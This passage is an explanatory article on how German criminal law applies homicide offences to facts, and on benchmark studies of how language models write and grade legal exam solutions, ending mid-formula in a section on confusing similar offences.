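# Why language models confuse similar offences and get legal subsumption wrong, and what legal fine-tuning can fix

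## How an offence is applied to facts, and how a language model writes

Subsumption is the step in legal reasoning where a lawyer checks whether the facts of a case satisfy each element of a legal rule. An element is a single condition, such as the death of a person or the intent to kill. Law students in German-speaking countries practise this step from their first term by matching invented cases to the right provision. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write solutions to the same cases. Their solutions usually read well, but some contain typical errors. The model picks an offence similar to the right one, skips an element, or supports an element with a fact that the case does not contain.

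### The four steps of a legal opinion

German legal analysis starts from a statute and follows a fixed structure. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026), a test of language models on German exam cases, describes this structure in four steps. The *Obersatz* states the hypothesis that a person may be liable under a particular provision because of a particular act. The *Definition* explains what an element of the provision means. The *Subsumtion* checks whether the facts meet that definition, and the *Ergebnis* states the result. A provision with several elements needs the two middle steps for each one.

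"Subsumption" can therefore mean the whole method of applying a rule (the broad sense) or only the step of tying facts to an element (the narrow sense).

Lawyers call this way of writing the opinion style (*Gutachtenstil*), because the conclusion comes after the reasoning. German courts write in the judgment style (*Urteilsstil*), which gives the result first and then justifies it. Students learn the opinion style, and examiners grade the whole written solution, including how well it ties each element of the offence to the facts.

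The scaffold is based on a syllogism. The major premise is the rule that whoever fulfils elements T₁, T₂, … Tₙ incurs consequence R. The minor premise is that A's conduct fulfils T₁, T₂, … Tₙ, and the conclusion is that A incurs R. If any element is missing, R does not follow. Most of the difficulty is in establishing the minor premise, because the facts are described in everyday words ("B had gone to bed") and the rule in legal ones ("perfidiously"). A definition narrows that gap by breaking the element into smaller conditions, each of which needs its own subsumption. The graded written form is specifically German, but Nagl and colleagues stress that lawyers across the civil-law world use the same reasoning.

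### A kills sleeping B

B goes to bed suspecting nothing. A enters the room, sees that B is asleep, takes advantage of this and intentionally stabs B to death. Nobody knows A's motive.

The basic provision is section 212 of the German Criminal Code, *Totschlag*. In the official English translation, Gesetze im Internet's *German Criminal Code*, it applies to anyone who kills a person "without being a murderer" under section 211. The penalty is five to fifteen years' imprisonment, or life in especially serious cases.

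An opinion opens with the hypothesis that A may be liable under section 212(1) for stabbing B. The first element is killing another person, which means causing another human being's death. A did that by stabbing B. The second element is intent, which comes from section 15, in the general part of the Code. Section 212 does not mention it, so anyone who reads only that section will miss it. Intent means, roughly, knowing and wanting what one does, and A wanted B dead. Section 212 also contains the phrase "without being a murderer", but *Zur Reformbedürftigkeit der §§ 211 ff. StGB* (Wanner, 2025), a paper on reforming the homicide provisions, reports general agreement that the phrase has no meaning of its own, so it does not add a third element. The opinion then asks whether anything justifies or excuses the act, such as self-defence. Nothing in the facts does, so A is liable under section 212.

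Section 211, *Mord*, adds one requirement and replaces the range of penalties with a single one, imprisonment for life. The killing must meet at least one of nine murder criteria, which fall into three groups:

- the motive: a lust to kill, sexual gratification, greed or otherwise base motives;
- the manner: perfidy, cruelty or means that constitute a public danger;
- the purpose: to facilitate or to cover up another offence.

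According to Wanner, the courts treat this list as closed. Sections 211 and 212 are therefore a clear example of similar offences, meaning offences that share most elements and differ in one or a few.

Only perfidy (*Heimtücke*) remains, because A's motive and purpose are unknown and nothing in the facts suggests cruelty or danger to the public. Wanner quotes the standing definition of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest criminal court, under which the offender acts with hostile intent and consciously exploits the victim's unsuspecting state, and the resulting defencelessness, in order to kill. According to teaching notes from Freie Universität Berlin, victims are defenceless if, because they are unsuspecting, they cannot defend themselves or can do so only to a much reduced degree, and exploitation requires that this made the killing easier and that the offender was aware of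 it.

The Berlin notes list sleeping and unconscious victims as problem cases for the "unsuspecting" requirement, because such a person expects nothing at all. The Federal Court holds that people who lie down to sleep without fear of attack take their trust with them into sleep, so they count as unsuspecting. Someone who falls unconscious has not chosen to do so, and killing that person is normally an offence under section 212 rather than murder. B was therefore unsuspecting, and for that reason defenceless. A recognised this and exploited it, so A is guilty of murder.

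The case turns on the fact that B was asleep. If B had been awake and facing an attacker who had announced the attack, every other element would still be met, but A would be liable under section 212 and face five to fifteen years in prison instead of life. A solution that correctly names both provisions and defines perfidy still fails if it doesn't apply the definition to B's sleep.

The answer depends on the courts' definition. Because the life sentence is mandatory, many scholars read perfidy more narrowly. Some require a particularly reprehensible breach of trust, others a cunning method. If A were a burglar whom B had never met, the first group would find no breach of trust and would apply only section 212. Wanner concedes that a lawyer can often make a good argument for or against perfidy, and the same goes for base motives.

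### Aggravated form or separate offence

German lawyers also disagree about how the two provisions relate. Nearly all scholars regard section 212 as the basic offence and section 211 as its aggravated form, with murder containing every element of *Totschlag* plus one more. The Federal Court of Justice has long held that the two are independent offences.

*Lösungsskizze Fall 9–11 (§§ 211, 212, 216 StGB)* (Degen, Kunovic and Wache, 2026), a model solution for students at Freiburg, collects the arguments on whether murder is an aggravated form of *Totschlag* or, as the courts hold, a separate offence. Two points support the courts. Section 211 comes before section 212, whereas an aggravated form normally follows its basic offence, and the Code uses the words "murderer" and "killer" as if they were different kinds of person. Scholars answer that this vocabulary is a relic of the Nazi doctrine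 of offender types. Wanner traces it to a law of September 1941; until then, the law had distinguished murder from *Totschlag* by deliberation. Scholars also point to the elements the two offences share, but the Court replies that robbery contains theft and nobody calls robbery an aggravated theft. The scholars' position seems stronger, because the order and wording of the sections have a historical explanation and the courts' view leads to odd results for accomplices.

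The dispute does not affect A, who acts alone. It matters in practice because of section 28 of the Code, which deals with special personal characteristics. If such a characteristic is the basis of liability, an accomplice who lacks it is still liable for the same offence but receives a reduced sentence under section 28(1). If it only aggravates the offence, it counts only for the person who has it, under section 28(2). *§§ 28 Abs. 1 und 2 StGB in Zusammenhang mit der Teilnahme* (2017) explains that the criteria of motive and purpose are personal in this sense. Perfidy describes the act, so section 28 does not apply to it.

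Suppose C persuaded A to kill B while B was asleep. C knew about the perfidy and so abetted a murder on either view. If C had left the method entirely to A, C would have lacked intent as to the perfidy and could not be liable for it.

Suppose instead that B is awake and forewarned, A kills for an inheritance, and C, who knows this, has no base motive or purpose of their own. The courts treat greed as part of the basis of murder, so C has abetted murder, with a reduced sentence of three to fifteen years. Most scholars treat greed as an aggravation personal to A, so C has abetted only *Totschlag*, with a sentence of five to fifteen years. Degen and colleagues criticise the courts' view because it gives the person who abetted the graver crime the lower minimum sentence. The reverse case is also a problem for that view. If C is greedy and A meets no murder criterion, the courts can convict C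 only of abetting *Totschlag*.

The courts have made an exception to the scheme for accomplices whose personal criterion differs from the killer's. In one of the Freiburg cases, a shop assistant who has been stealing from his employer pays a contract killer 20,000 euros to kill the colleague who is about to report him. She kills from greed, while he wants to cover up his thefts. The Federal Court denies him the reduction, which, as Degen and colleagues note, goes against the wording of section 28(1).

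A good opinion takes up the dispute only where it affects the outcome. In another Freiburg case, a niece hires someone to kill her rich aunt. Both she and the killer act from greed, so both views lead to the same conviction, and the solution leaves the dispute undecided. Writing such an opinion therefore takes the skill to recognise when the dispute matters, as well as the ability to recite it.

### The same word for different offences

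*Totschlag* is also an offence in Switzerland, but it is not the ordinary intentional killing that the term covers in Germany. Article 111 of the Swiss Criminal Code covers intentional homicide, which carries at least five years. Article 112, murder, applies where the offender acts in a "particularly unscrupulous manner" (English wording from Zurkinden (2024), *Introduction Swiss Criminal Law*) and carries life or at least ten years. Article 113, *Totschlag*, requires extreme emotion that is excusable in the circumstances or a state of profound psychological stress (wording from Lawbrary's *Swiss Criminal Code*), and carries one to ten years. Lawyers call this a privileged offence, because an additional element lowers the penalty. *Strafrecht BT I*, a Zurich lecture by Thommen (2024), gives conviction figures for 2022 of 81 for intentional homicide, 22 for murder and one for *Totschlag*.

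English translations add to the confusion. The official English translation of the German Criminal Code renders section 212 as "Murder (Totschlag)" and section 211 as "Murder under specific aggravating circumstances (Mord)". Andoor (2020), in *Homicide in German Law*, translates section 212 as "Manslaughter", which is also the English heading of Swiss Article 113. Austrian law defines the two offences in a third way. A killing needs no special criterion to count as *Mord* (JUSLINE, *§ 75 StGB Mord*), and *Totschlag* covers killing in a generally understandable violent emotion (JUSLINE, *§ 76 StGB Totschlag*).

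| | Germany | Switzerland | Austria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional killing, nothing more | § 212 *Totschlag*: 5 to 15 years | Art. 111 *Vorsätzliche Tötung*: at least 5 years | § 75 *Mord*: 10 to 20 years or life |
| With an aggravating element | § 211 *Mord*: life | Art. 112 *Mord*: at least 10 years or life | also § 75 |
| In understandable strong emotion | § 213, less serious case of *Totschlag*: 1 to 10 years | Art. 113 *Totschlag*: 1 to 10 years | § 76 *Totschlag*: 5 to 10 years |

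The last row is only an approximate match. The case named in section 213 is narrower than the Swiss offence because the victim must have provoked the offender to rage by ill-treatment or serious insult, through no fault of the offender, and the offender must have acted on the spot. Indian law draws a different distinction, between culpable homicide and murder.

The tests differ as well as the labels. In Germany a single listed criterion makes a killing murder, whereas a Swiss court weighs all the inner and outer circumstances, and mitigating ones can offset aggravating ones. Thommen lists killing a sleeping victim as an example of perfidy, and quotes a ruling about spouses and close relatives killed in their sleep. The fact that B was asleep therefore supports applying Article 112 but isn't decisive. If A were a wife whom B had terrorised for years, a Swiss court might even apply Article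 113, since Thommen gives the shooting of a domestic tyrant as an example of profound stress. German courts refuse to apply section 213 to murder, so in the same case they would start from a life sentence.

The German dispute about accomplices also does not apply to Swiss law. Thommen's outline treats murder as an aggravated form of Article 111, and under Article 27 personal circumstances count only for the participant who has them.

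### How a language model produces a solution

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with typically billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Developers set these numbers by training the network to predict the next token in a very large collection of documents. A token may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. A long German compound such as *Heimtückemerkmal* usually splits into several tokens.

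To write, the network takes all the text so far and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software selects one token, appends it and runs the network again on the longer text, until a token comes up that marks the end. For a text of tokens x₁ to xₙ this amounts to

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁),

where each factor is the probability of one token given everything before it. The selection usually involves chance. A setting called temperature controls how much: near zero the software nearly always takes the most probable token, and at higher values less probable ones come up more often. Nagl and colleagues used temperatures between 0.6 and 1.0 and collected one solution per model and task, so a second run could have produced a different text.

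Suppose that a model has received the case of A and B and has written as far as "A is therefore guilty of". The next word might be "murder" with a probability of 0.7 and "manslaughter" with 0.2 (the figures are invented). Unless a developer has added a tool for this, no separate component looks up section 211 or checks its elements. Any checking has to happen within the network's computation or in the text already written, which now serves as input. The order of writing can therefore matter. In the opinion style, the words about B's sleep precede the result and can influence it, whereas the judgment style states the result before the reasons. The opinion style does not guarantee a correct result, though, and Nagl and colleagues warn that fluent prose can mask a missing subsumption step.

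Many recent models write a chain of thought, an intermediate reasoning text, before they answer. They produce it token by token, like any other text, and then build the answer on it, much as a student makes notes before writing out a solution. The chain of thought can contain a correct distinction that is missing from the final answer, and it is not a reliable record of how the network arrived at that answer.

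Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, run it on their own machines and train it further. This makes such models attractive to courts and law firms that are not allowed to send case files to an outside company. Users can access a closed model only through its provider. Nagl and colleagues tested six models of each kind, including the open DeepSeek-V4-Pro and the closed GPT-5.4. Users of open-weight models do not need their own hardware, and the BenGER team ran its open models through a hosting company. A developer can also release a model's weights without publishing its training data.

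Fine-tuning means training an existing model further for a particular purpose, which changes its parameters. Supervised fine-tuning uses example questions with answers, such as exam cases with sample solutions, and makes answers of that kind more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, which are scored, and training makes answers like the higher-scoring ones more probable. Putting the text of section 211 into the question changes the model's input but not its parameters, so it is not fine-tuning.

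Hallucination is fluent output that its source does not support. In a legal solution, it can be an invented fact, rule, definition or authority. A model might write that A killed B out of jealousy, although the motive is unknown, and then find a base motive from that. It might also state that murder under German law requires deliberation, which was correct until 1941. A wrong-norm error, by contrast, is a well-formed solution that argues from a real rule which does not govern the case. For example, a model might test A, in a German case, for the profound psychological stress of Swiss Article 113, and it may quote and apply that rule accurately.

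## How legal solutions are graded, and how open models score

To count errors like these, someone has to grade whole solutions against the facts and the law. Nagl and colleagues did this for German law and ran their systems in May 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so the scores below are for that spring's systems. The scores also depend on the grader, and graders of legal exams often disagree by several points on the same answer.

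### Cases, systems and rubric

BenGER contains 596 exam cases. Of these, 581 come from a German journal for law students, the *Zeitschrift für das Juristische Studium*, which published each one with an expert's solution. They cover civil, criminal and public law and range from early exercises to state examination papers. Lawyers on the research team wrote the other 15 for the study, at medium difficulty. BenGER also includes 531 short questions to be answered yes or no with a brief legal reason.

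The twelve systems, half of them open-weight, received instructions in German to write a full opinion with precise citations and no invented facts. They had no search or other tools, so they had to recall the law from their parameters.

Thirty-three people also wrote 220 solutions to the 15 new cases, with two hours per case. Most were law students, graduates or legal trainees, and five were laypeople. They wrote 65 of the solutions using statutes, legal databases, literature and the internet. For the other 155, they could also use any language model.

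The rubric awards up to 100 points under ten headings:

- 20 points for the correct result;
- 15 each for legal knowledge and for subsumption in the narrow sense;
- 10 each for spotting the issues, choosing the right legal bases, going into depth at the right places, and method;
- 5 for organisation, 3 for terminology and 2 for formalities.

A solution passes with 50 points, equivalent to 4 points on the German scale of 0 to 18. The grader must give no points for keywords without a definition or subsumption, must accept defensible alternatives, and must not penalise the same mistake twice. The grader was an LLM, GPT-5.4-mini, itself one of the twelve systems. It received the facts, the reference solution and the solution to be graded, but was not told who wrote the solution.

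A solution can pass under this rubric and still reach the wrong offence. Suppose a solution to the case of A and the sleeping B defines perfidy correctly but misapplies the definition and concludes that section 212 applies. The rubric suggests 10 to 14 of the 20 result points when the main tendency is right but one essential result is wrong. The solution would also lose points for subsumption, but it could keep most of the remaining points and pass.

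### Open, closed and human scores

The table gives the average points and, in brackets, the pass rate. The last column shows the share of short questions on which the system correctly chose yes or no.

| System | Weights | 15 new cases | 581 published cases | Yes/no accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | closed | 68.3 (93%) | 61.8 (83%) | 83% |
| Opus-4.7 | closed | 69.3 (93%) | 58.7 (76%) | 81% |
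| GPT-5.4 | closed | 66.6 (100%) | 60.4 (78%) | 79% |
| Sonnet-4.6 | closed | 58.9 (73%) | 51.5 (50%) | 81% |
| Gemini Flash or Flash-Lite | closed | 63.5 (87%) | 44.6 (26%) | 76% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | closed | 58.6 (73%) | 49.7 (46%) | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | open | 56.1 (67%) | 50.1 (45%) | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | open | 49.3 (47%) | 45.9 (30%) | 69% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | open | 49.4 (40%) | 44.2 (25%) | 78% |
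| Qwen3.6-35B | open | 42.4 (27%) | 39.8 (13%) | 71% |
| Qwen3-235B | open | 41.9 (20%) | 35.9 (6%) | 73% |
| Llama-4 | open | 37.8 (20%) | 36.1 (4%) | 77% |
| Humans without AI | – | 50.0 (52%) | – | – |
| Humans with AI | – | 65.7 (88%) | – | – |

On the published cases, the closed systems pass about 60% of the time on average and the open-weight systems about 20%. The gap in points is smaller, 12 on the published cases and 18 on the new ones, because many open-weight solutions fall just short of the pass mark. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the exception among the open models, scoring about as well as Sonnet-4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini on both sets of full cases, though it stays 12 to 13 points behind the best closed system. The Gemini Flash row shows a large drop because the team used Gemini-3-Flash for the new cases and the lighter Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite for everything else.

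Some of the gap may come from the test conditions. Five of the six open-weight systems ran without an explicit thinking mode, while the providers of the closed systems do not disclose how much those systems reason before answering. On the new cases, length limits also cut off ten of the 90 open-weight solutions and two of the 90 closed ones. All ten open-weight solutions came from two Qwen models. On the published cases, the team regenerated 1,072 truncated solutions with a higher length limit, and the closed systems still scored higher.

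DeepSeek-V4-Pro also scored higher than people working without AI, 56.1 against 50.0, even though they could look up the law and the model could not. With only 15 cases, the margins of error overlap. The human score also reflects a two-hour limit and a group made up of students, trainees and a few laypeople rather than practising lawyers.

Participants who used AI gained 15.7 points on average (95% confidence interval 9.6 to 22.4). Among the 23 people who worked both with and without AI, the gain was 13.1. Their average with AI was 65.7, almost identical to the 65.8 that the four strongest closed systems reached alone. The study shows that AI helped these participants, but it does not show that they improved on what a good model would have written without them. Nobody recorded which models they used or how much of the AI's text they used.

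### Wrong norms and length without depth

Nagl and colleagues used the judge's scores to flag two main kinds of failure. A wrong-norm solution has sound method but low marks for legal bases and legal knowledge. A long but shallow solution has more than 2,000 words and gets at most half marks for subsumption and depth.

| Failure | Flagged solutions | Four strongest closed systems | Two smaller closed systems | Six open-weight systems |
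|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong norm, published cases | 541 of 6,959 | 3.3% | 7.1% | 11.0% |
| Wrong norm, new cases | 11 of 180 | 0% | 3.3% | 11.1% |
| Long but shallow, published cases | 992 of 6,959 | 20.2% | 4.6% | 13.5% |
| Long but shallow, new cases | 10 of 180 | 10.0% | 0% | 4.4% |

On the published cases, the open-weight systems produced roughly 380 of the 541 wrong-norm solutions, and they made this error at more than three times the rate of the strongest closed systems. This is the clearest qualitative difference between the two groups. A model that argues from the wrong provision may need the right one in its prompt or better recall of the code. More practice in the opinion style would not correct the error.

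An exam question from *LEXam* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025), a test built from law exams at the University of Zurich, illustrates such an error. A and B live in Switzerland and C lives in France. Under a clause in their contract, any dispute goes either to arbitration in Switzerland or to the French courts. B wants to start arbitration against A. The question is whether the Swiss Private International Law Act governs the validity of the clause.

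The professor's answer begins with Article 176, which decides when the Act's chapter on arbitration applies. One condition is that at least one party is domiciled outside Switzerland. The Federal Court counts only the parties to the proceedings, a reading the professor marks as disputed. A and B both live in Switzerland, so on that reading the Act does not apply. The model started from Article 193 instead, concluded that the Act applied and never mentioned where the parties live. Its clear structure, bold citation and firm conclusion would reassure a reader who did not know the Act.

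The strongest closed systems have the highest rate of long but shallow solutions, but they and the open-weight systems each account for about 470 of the 992. The 2,000-word threshold also favours terse models. On the published cases, GPT-5.4 averaged 2,649 words and Sonnet-4.6 averaged 2,796, while Llama-4 averaged 709. A Llama-4 solution can be just as shallow but will almost never be long enough to be flagged. The rate does show that length is a poor sign of quality even in the best systems, which often wrote at length but did too little with the facts on the point that decided the case.

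Only 119 of the published-case solutions show both failures. A separate flag for short solutions with missing subsumption caught ten of the 6,959. Many skipped elements could go uncounted, because the rubric uses the same ten headings for every case and doesn't list the elements each case requires. A solution that leaves out one element of five just loses a few points.

### One model with and without thinking

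Most of the open-weight systems ran without a thinking mode. To test how much one would have helped, Nagl and colleagues compared two official versions of Qwen3-235B, one that writes a chain of thought before answering and one that does not. They used the same prompts, settings, provider and judge for both.

Thinking raised the average on the new cases from 37.8 to 41.3 points and the pass rate from 10% to 18%. On the short questions, the average rose from 63.3 to 67.3, but each answer cost roughly 43 times as much. Both gains are small compared with the gap of about 28 points between this model and the strongest closed systems on the new cases. On the full cases, the thinking version's visible solutions were half as long (678 words against 1,356) and still scored slightly higher.

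The comparison is clean, but it covers only one rather weak model. A chain of thought can help only with law that the model can recall, so a stronger model might gain more from it. Still, the result rules out the simplest explanation of the gap, which is that open-weight models only lack a chain of thought.

### How far human graders disagree

All these points assume that a legal solution has a correct grade. *Jede Korrektur eine andere Note* (Hufeld 2024) tested that assumption with 15 exams written by beginners. Twenty-three people gave 230 grades in total, with 15 or 16 of them grading each exam. On a scale of 0 to 18, where 4 is a pass, the highest and lowest grades for the same exam differed by 6.47 points on average. Only 42% of the grades fell within one point of their exam's average. The same exam can therefore fail with one grader and pass comfortably with another.

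These graders had a model solution but no scheme that assigned points to its parts, according to *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a review of research on grading legal answers by BenGER's lead author. *KI-Unterstützung und Rohpunkteschemata* (Strecker, Hähnchen et al., 2025) compared graders with and without such a scheme in a German mock exam in public law and concluded that grading with one is more objective. Nagl reports a spread of 5.25 points without the scheme and 2.94 with it.

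Some of the disagreement between graders comes from carelessness or differing severity, which a grading scheme can reduce, and some comes from the law itself. German examination law gives candidates latitude in their answers (*Antwortspielraum*), so a grader may not mark a defensible and consistently argued solution as wrong. If A is a burglar unknown to B, a student may side with the scholars who deny perfidy, while the model solution follows the courts and convicts of murder. The student should not lose the result points for that, but a grader who has only the model solution may deduct them.

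A related rule covers follow-on errors, which are later steps that are wrong only because they build on an earlier mistake. The grader must judge these steps on the student's own premise. This requires following the argument through the whole solution, which is harder than checking for matches with a reference solution.

Nagl and colleagues measured the same disagreement in their own study. Three reviewers graded each of 45 solutions without knowing its origin: 15 by people without AI, 15 by people with AI and 15 by models. Even with the common rubric, the highest and lowest grades for a solution differed by an average of 23.9 raw points, or 5.2 points on the German scale. Reliability was 0.63 for a single reviewer and 0.84 for the average of three, where 1 means that all differences between grades reflect differences between solutions.

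### How far a model can replace them

These reviewers' average scores provide a check on the LLM judge. On the 30 solutions written by people, with or without AI, the judge's scores correlated with the reviewers' average at r = 0.76, where 1 would be a perfect linear relation. The judge was on average as strict as the reviewers, but on individual solutions it missed their average by 10.8 raw points, or 2.7 points on the German scale. On the 15 solutions written by models, the correlation fell to 0.64.

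Correlation alone cannot decide whether a judge may stand in for a person. As Nagl points out, a judge that sets every grade three points too high can still reach a correlation of one. The team therefore applied a replacement test, which works as follows:

1. Take one reviewer out of the group.
2. For each solution that this reviewer graded, compare the reviewer's grade and the judge's grade with the grades of the remaining reviewers, and record which is closer.
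3. Count a win for the judge if a statistical test confirms that it does well enough, with a small allowance because a model is cheaper than a person.
4. Repeat this for every reviewer. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

On human-written solutions, GPT-5.4-mini beat three of five reviewers and passed, but the pass is uncertain because the confidence interval for the share of reviewers beaten runs from 0.15 to 0.95. On model-written solutions it beat none, and five other judges, including Opus-4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, also failed. Each of those comparisons used only 7 to 11 solutions, so even a good judge would have found it hard to win. But agreement was also weaker, with GPT-5.4-mini coming at least as close as the human reviewer in 41% of comparisons, compared with 62% for human-written solutions.

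This is a problem for the main results, because all twelve systems' scores are for model-written solutions. METEOR, a cruder measure, scores how closely a solution's words match those of the reference. On the 15 model-written solutions, it correlated with the human grades at 0.78, higher than the judge did. The sample is tiny, longer solutions partly explain the correlation, and METEOR cannot distinguish a correct use of "unsuspecting" from a wrong one. Still, on this evidence, the judge's grade for an individual model solution can't be treated as equivalent to an examiner's.

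The ranking of the systems is more reliable. When the other five judges graded the same solutions to the new cases, their rankings correlated with the original one at 0.92 to 0.97. The scores themselves varied much more between judges. Averaged over all systems, 62% of solutions passed under GPT-5.4-mini, 58% under Opus-4.7 and 88% under Qwen3.5-397B. Llama-4 received 29 points from Opus-4.7 and 52 from Qwen3.5-397B for the same texts. It is therefore safe to conclude that the strongest closed systems led in May 2026, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pass rate of 45% depends on the judge used.

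Averages can also hide errors for which an examiner would fail an answer. Nagl describes a Polish study of the exam for the public-procurement appeals board. An LLM judge with the official criteria and the correct legal analysis gave three model-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The exam committee had given them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for cardinal errors. Confusing two similar offences could be such an error, since most of the text can still look right after one false step. According to Nagl, no one has yet tested an automatic grader of legal answers by deliberately varying defensible alternatives or follow-on errors.

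### What makes a model a better grader

*GradeLegal* (Al Zubaer, Wendlinger et al., 2026) tested 27 models as graders of student work, using 71 take-home solutions to one criminal-law case and 16 solutions to one public-law mock exam. Each model graded every solution three times under four conditions: with minimal instructions, with a points rubric, with a sample solution, and with both the rubric and the sample solution.

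The measure was quadratic weighted kappa, which compares the disagreement between two graders with the disagreement that chance would produce:

κ = 1 − Σ wᵢⱼ Oᵢⱼ / Σ wᵢⱼ Eᵢⱼ, with wᵢⱼ proportional to (i − j)².

Here Oᵢⱼ is how often one grader gave grade i and the other grade j, and Eᵢⱼ is how often this would happen if the two graded independently. The weight grows with the square of the gap between the grades, so a six-point gap counts 36 times as much as a one-point gap. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance.

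| Grader and materials | Criminal law | Public law |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal instructions | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5, sample solution | 0.39 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5, rubric | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5, both | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Mistral-Large-3 (open), both | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3-235B thinking (open), both | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Three large open models, median grade, both | 0.47 | 0.88 |

The rubric helped GPT-5 more than the sample solution did, although the rubric contained less legal detail. Al Zubaer and colleagues conclude that a model must be given the number of points each step is worth. With minimal instructions, most models performed close to chance. But GPT-5.1 agreed less with the human graders when it had both the rubric and the sample solution than when it had neither.

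The public-law value of 0.91 equals the agreement between the instructor and human assistants who used the rubric, but it is based on 16 solutions. In criminal law, GPT-5 came within one point of the human grade for 42% of the solutions and was off by two or more points for the rest. There is no figure for how well human graders agreed on that case, so it is unclear how much better anyone could do. The difference between the two results is weak evidence about criminal law itself, because the criminal-law solutions were more than four times as long as the others and a legal expert other than the instructor wrote their rubric afterwards.

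Legal specialisation brought no advantage in this test. Saul-54B, an open model adapted to legal text, could not process the long criminal-law solutions and reached at most 0.16 in public law. The smaller Saul-7B often failed to return a grade in the required format. Both are older than most of the general models in the comparison, so this is weak evidence against legal training in general. It does show that familiarity with legal language is not enough for grading, which also requires a model to handle long inputs and follow instructions closely. For a faculty that must keep exam scripts on its own machines, a group of general open models was the better choice.

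### Swiss exams and the same gap

Fan and colleagues provide a second set of scores, for Swiss, European and international law. Their collection has 2,841 open and 2,045 multiple-choice questions from exams held between 2016 and 2023. The newest models they tested date from late 2025. Three LLM judges graded each open answer against the professor's solution, and the lowest grade counted.

GPT-5 scored highest on the open questions, with 70.2 points out of 100. The best open-weight model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, scored 57.4, Llama-4-Maverick 47.3 and the small Llama-3.1-8B 10.0. The best closed model thus led the best open one by about 13 points, close to the 12 to 13 points in the German cases half a year later. The two independent tests used different scales and models, so the similar results do not show that the gap stayed constant. Answers were weaker on questions of Swiss law than on international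 or general ones, and weaker in criminal and private law than in public law. There are no student scores for comparison.

On the Swiss data, the combined judge passed the replacement test on model-written answers, beating all three legal experts on a sample of 50 without any allowance. This is consistent with the German result, because the Swiss sample was more than three times as large and its reference answers average only 248 words, many of them lists of points to affirm or deny. Such answers are easier to grade than a full opinion that may reach its result by different reasoning. The experts also agreed only moderately, with a weighted kappa of 0.49.

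### Published cases and what models may have seen

Contamination means that a model's training data contained the test questions or their answers. The journal cases in BenGER and the Zurich exams were freely available online before the tests, so a model could have learnt the professor's solution to a case and reproduced parts of it without being able to solve a new one.

Nagl and colleagues did not test for memorised text. Their 15 new cases and 531 short questions were unpublished when the models answered them, and the systems ranked in broadly the same order as on the journal cases. This makes it less likely that the ranking arose because one provider's training data happened to include the journal cases, but contamination could still have raised all scores alike. The systems scored higher on the new cases, but these were probably easier than many of the published ones, so the difference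 doesn't show whether there was contamination. In the Swiss data, scores fall for more recent exams, especially from 2019. Older exams may have had more time to spread through training data, but Fan and colleagues point to harder questions and a changing mix of courses.

Al Zubaer's team avoided most of the problem by using student scripts that are not public, but this means other researchers cannot check the grading. The new German cases are now public, along with their model solutions, so a model trained after mid-2026 may have seen both.

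### What a verdict leaves out

A test that checks only the verdict would have given a misleading picture of the open models, though it is much cheaper and would avoid most disputes about grading. On the short German questions, Llama-4 chose the correct yes or no 77% of the time and GPT-5.4 79%. On the published cases, where the models had to find the provisions and work through the elements, Llama-4 passed 4% and GPT-5.4 78%. The short questions already point to the legal problem and allow only two answers, so a model can do well on them without being able to build a solution.

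Multiple choice has a similar weakness. Fan and colleagues took questions with five statements, each of which may be true or false, and varied the number of answer options. Five statements allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations. With four options, Gemini-2.5-Pro was right 69% of the time and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3 59%. With all 32, their scores fell to 36% and 16%. Some fall is inevitable because guessing becomes harder. But with four options, a model that judges two statements correctly can often eliminate the wrong answers, whereas with 32 it must judge all five correctly, as it must for the elements of a five-element offence. If errors on the statements were independent, 36% would correspond to about 81% accuracy per statement and 16% to about 69%.

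On full cases, the verdict and the reasoning rarely differed in quality. Of the 6,959 solutions to the published cases, the judge flagged only 18 for a correct result with weak subsumption and 16 for a wrong result with sound subsumption. Such mismatches were more common on the short questions. Of 6,365 answers, 1,541 gave the wrong yes or no. Another 175 were right but rested on weak subsumption, and a test that checks only the verdict would count them as full successes. The rate of such answers was 4.2% for open-weight systems and 1.0% for the strongest closed ones. In 222 answers, the subsumption was sound but the stated decision was wrong.

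## Choosing the wrong one of two similar offences

BenGER's flag for wrong-norm errors covers any wrong rule, however unrelated to the right one. Research on Indian and Chinese criminal law has looked at a narrower error, in which the model picks an offence that closely resembles the right one. *LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for hallucinations in legal AI systems, distinguishes mistaking one legal concept for another from misstating an element of the right concept, because choosing the wrong concept misdirects all the reasoning that follows.

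### What two similar offences share

Writing each offence as a set of elements shows how close two offences are. In German law, section 212 is {killing, intent} and section 211 is {killing, intent, murder criterion}. In other pairs, each offence has one element that the other lacks. *Distinguish Confusing Law Articles for Legal Judgment Prediction* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two Chinese bribery provisions. Article 385 applies to state officials who use their position to demand or accept money in return for a benefit, and Article 163 applies to employees of companies and other organisations who do the same. In one of the paper's cases, Tian worked in a land registry and took 25,000 yuan for helping someone with a forged land record. In another, Gong, a company manager, took 40,000 yuan from a contractor. Both descriptions mention a position, a favour and cash, and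 which article applies depends only on who the employer is.

A description can therefore match an offence in nearly every word and still say little about whether that offence or its neighbour applies. Bayes' rule makes this precise. Let s be the wording about the shared elements and d the wording about the one that differs. If s and d are independent given the offence, then

P(O₁ | s, d) / P(O₂ | s, d) = [P(O₁) / P(O₂)] · [P(s | O₁) / P(s | O₂)] · [P(d | O₁) / P(d | O₂)].

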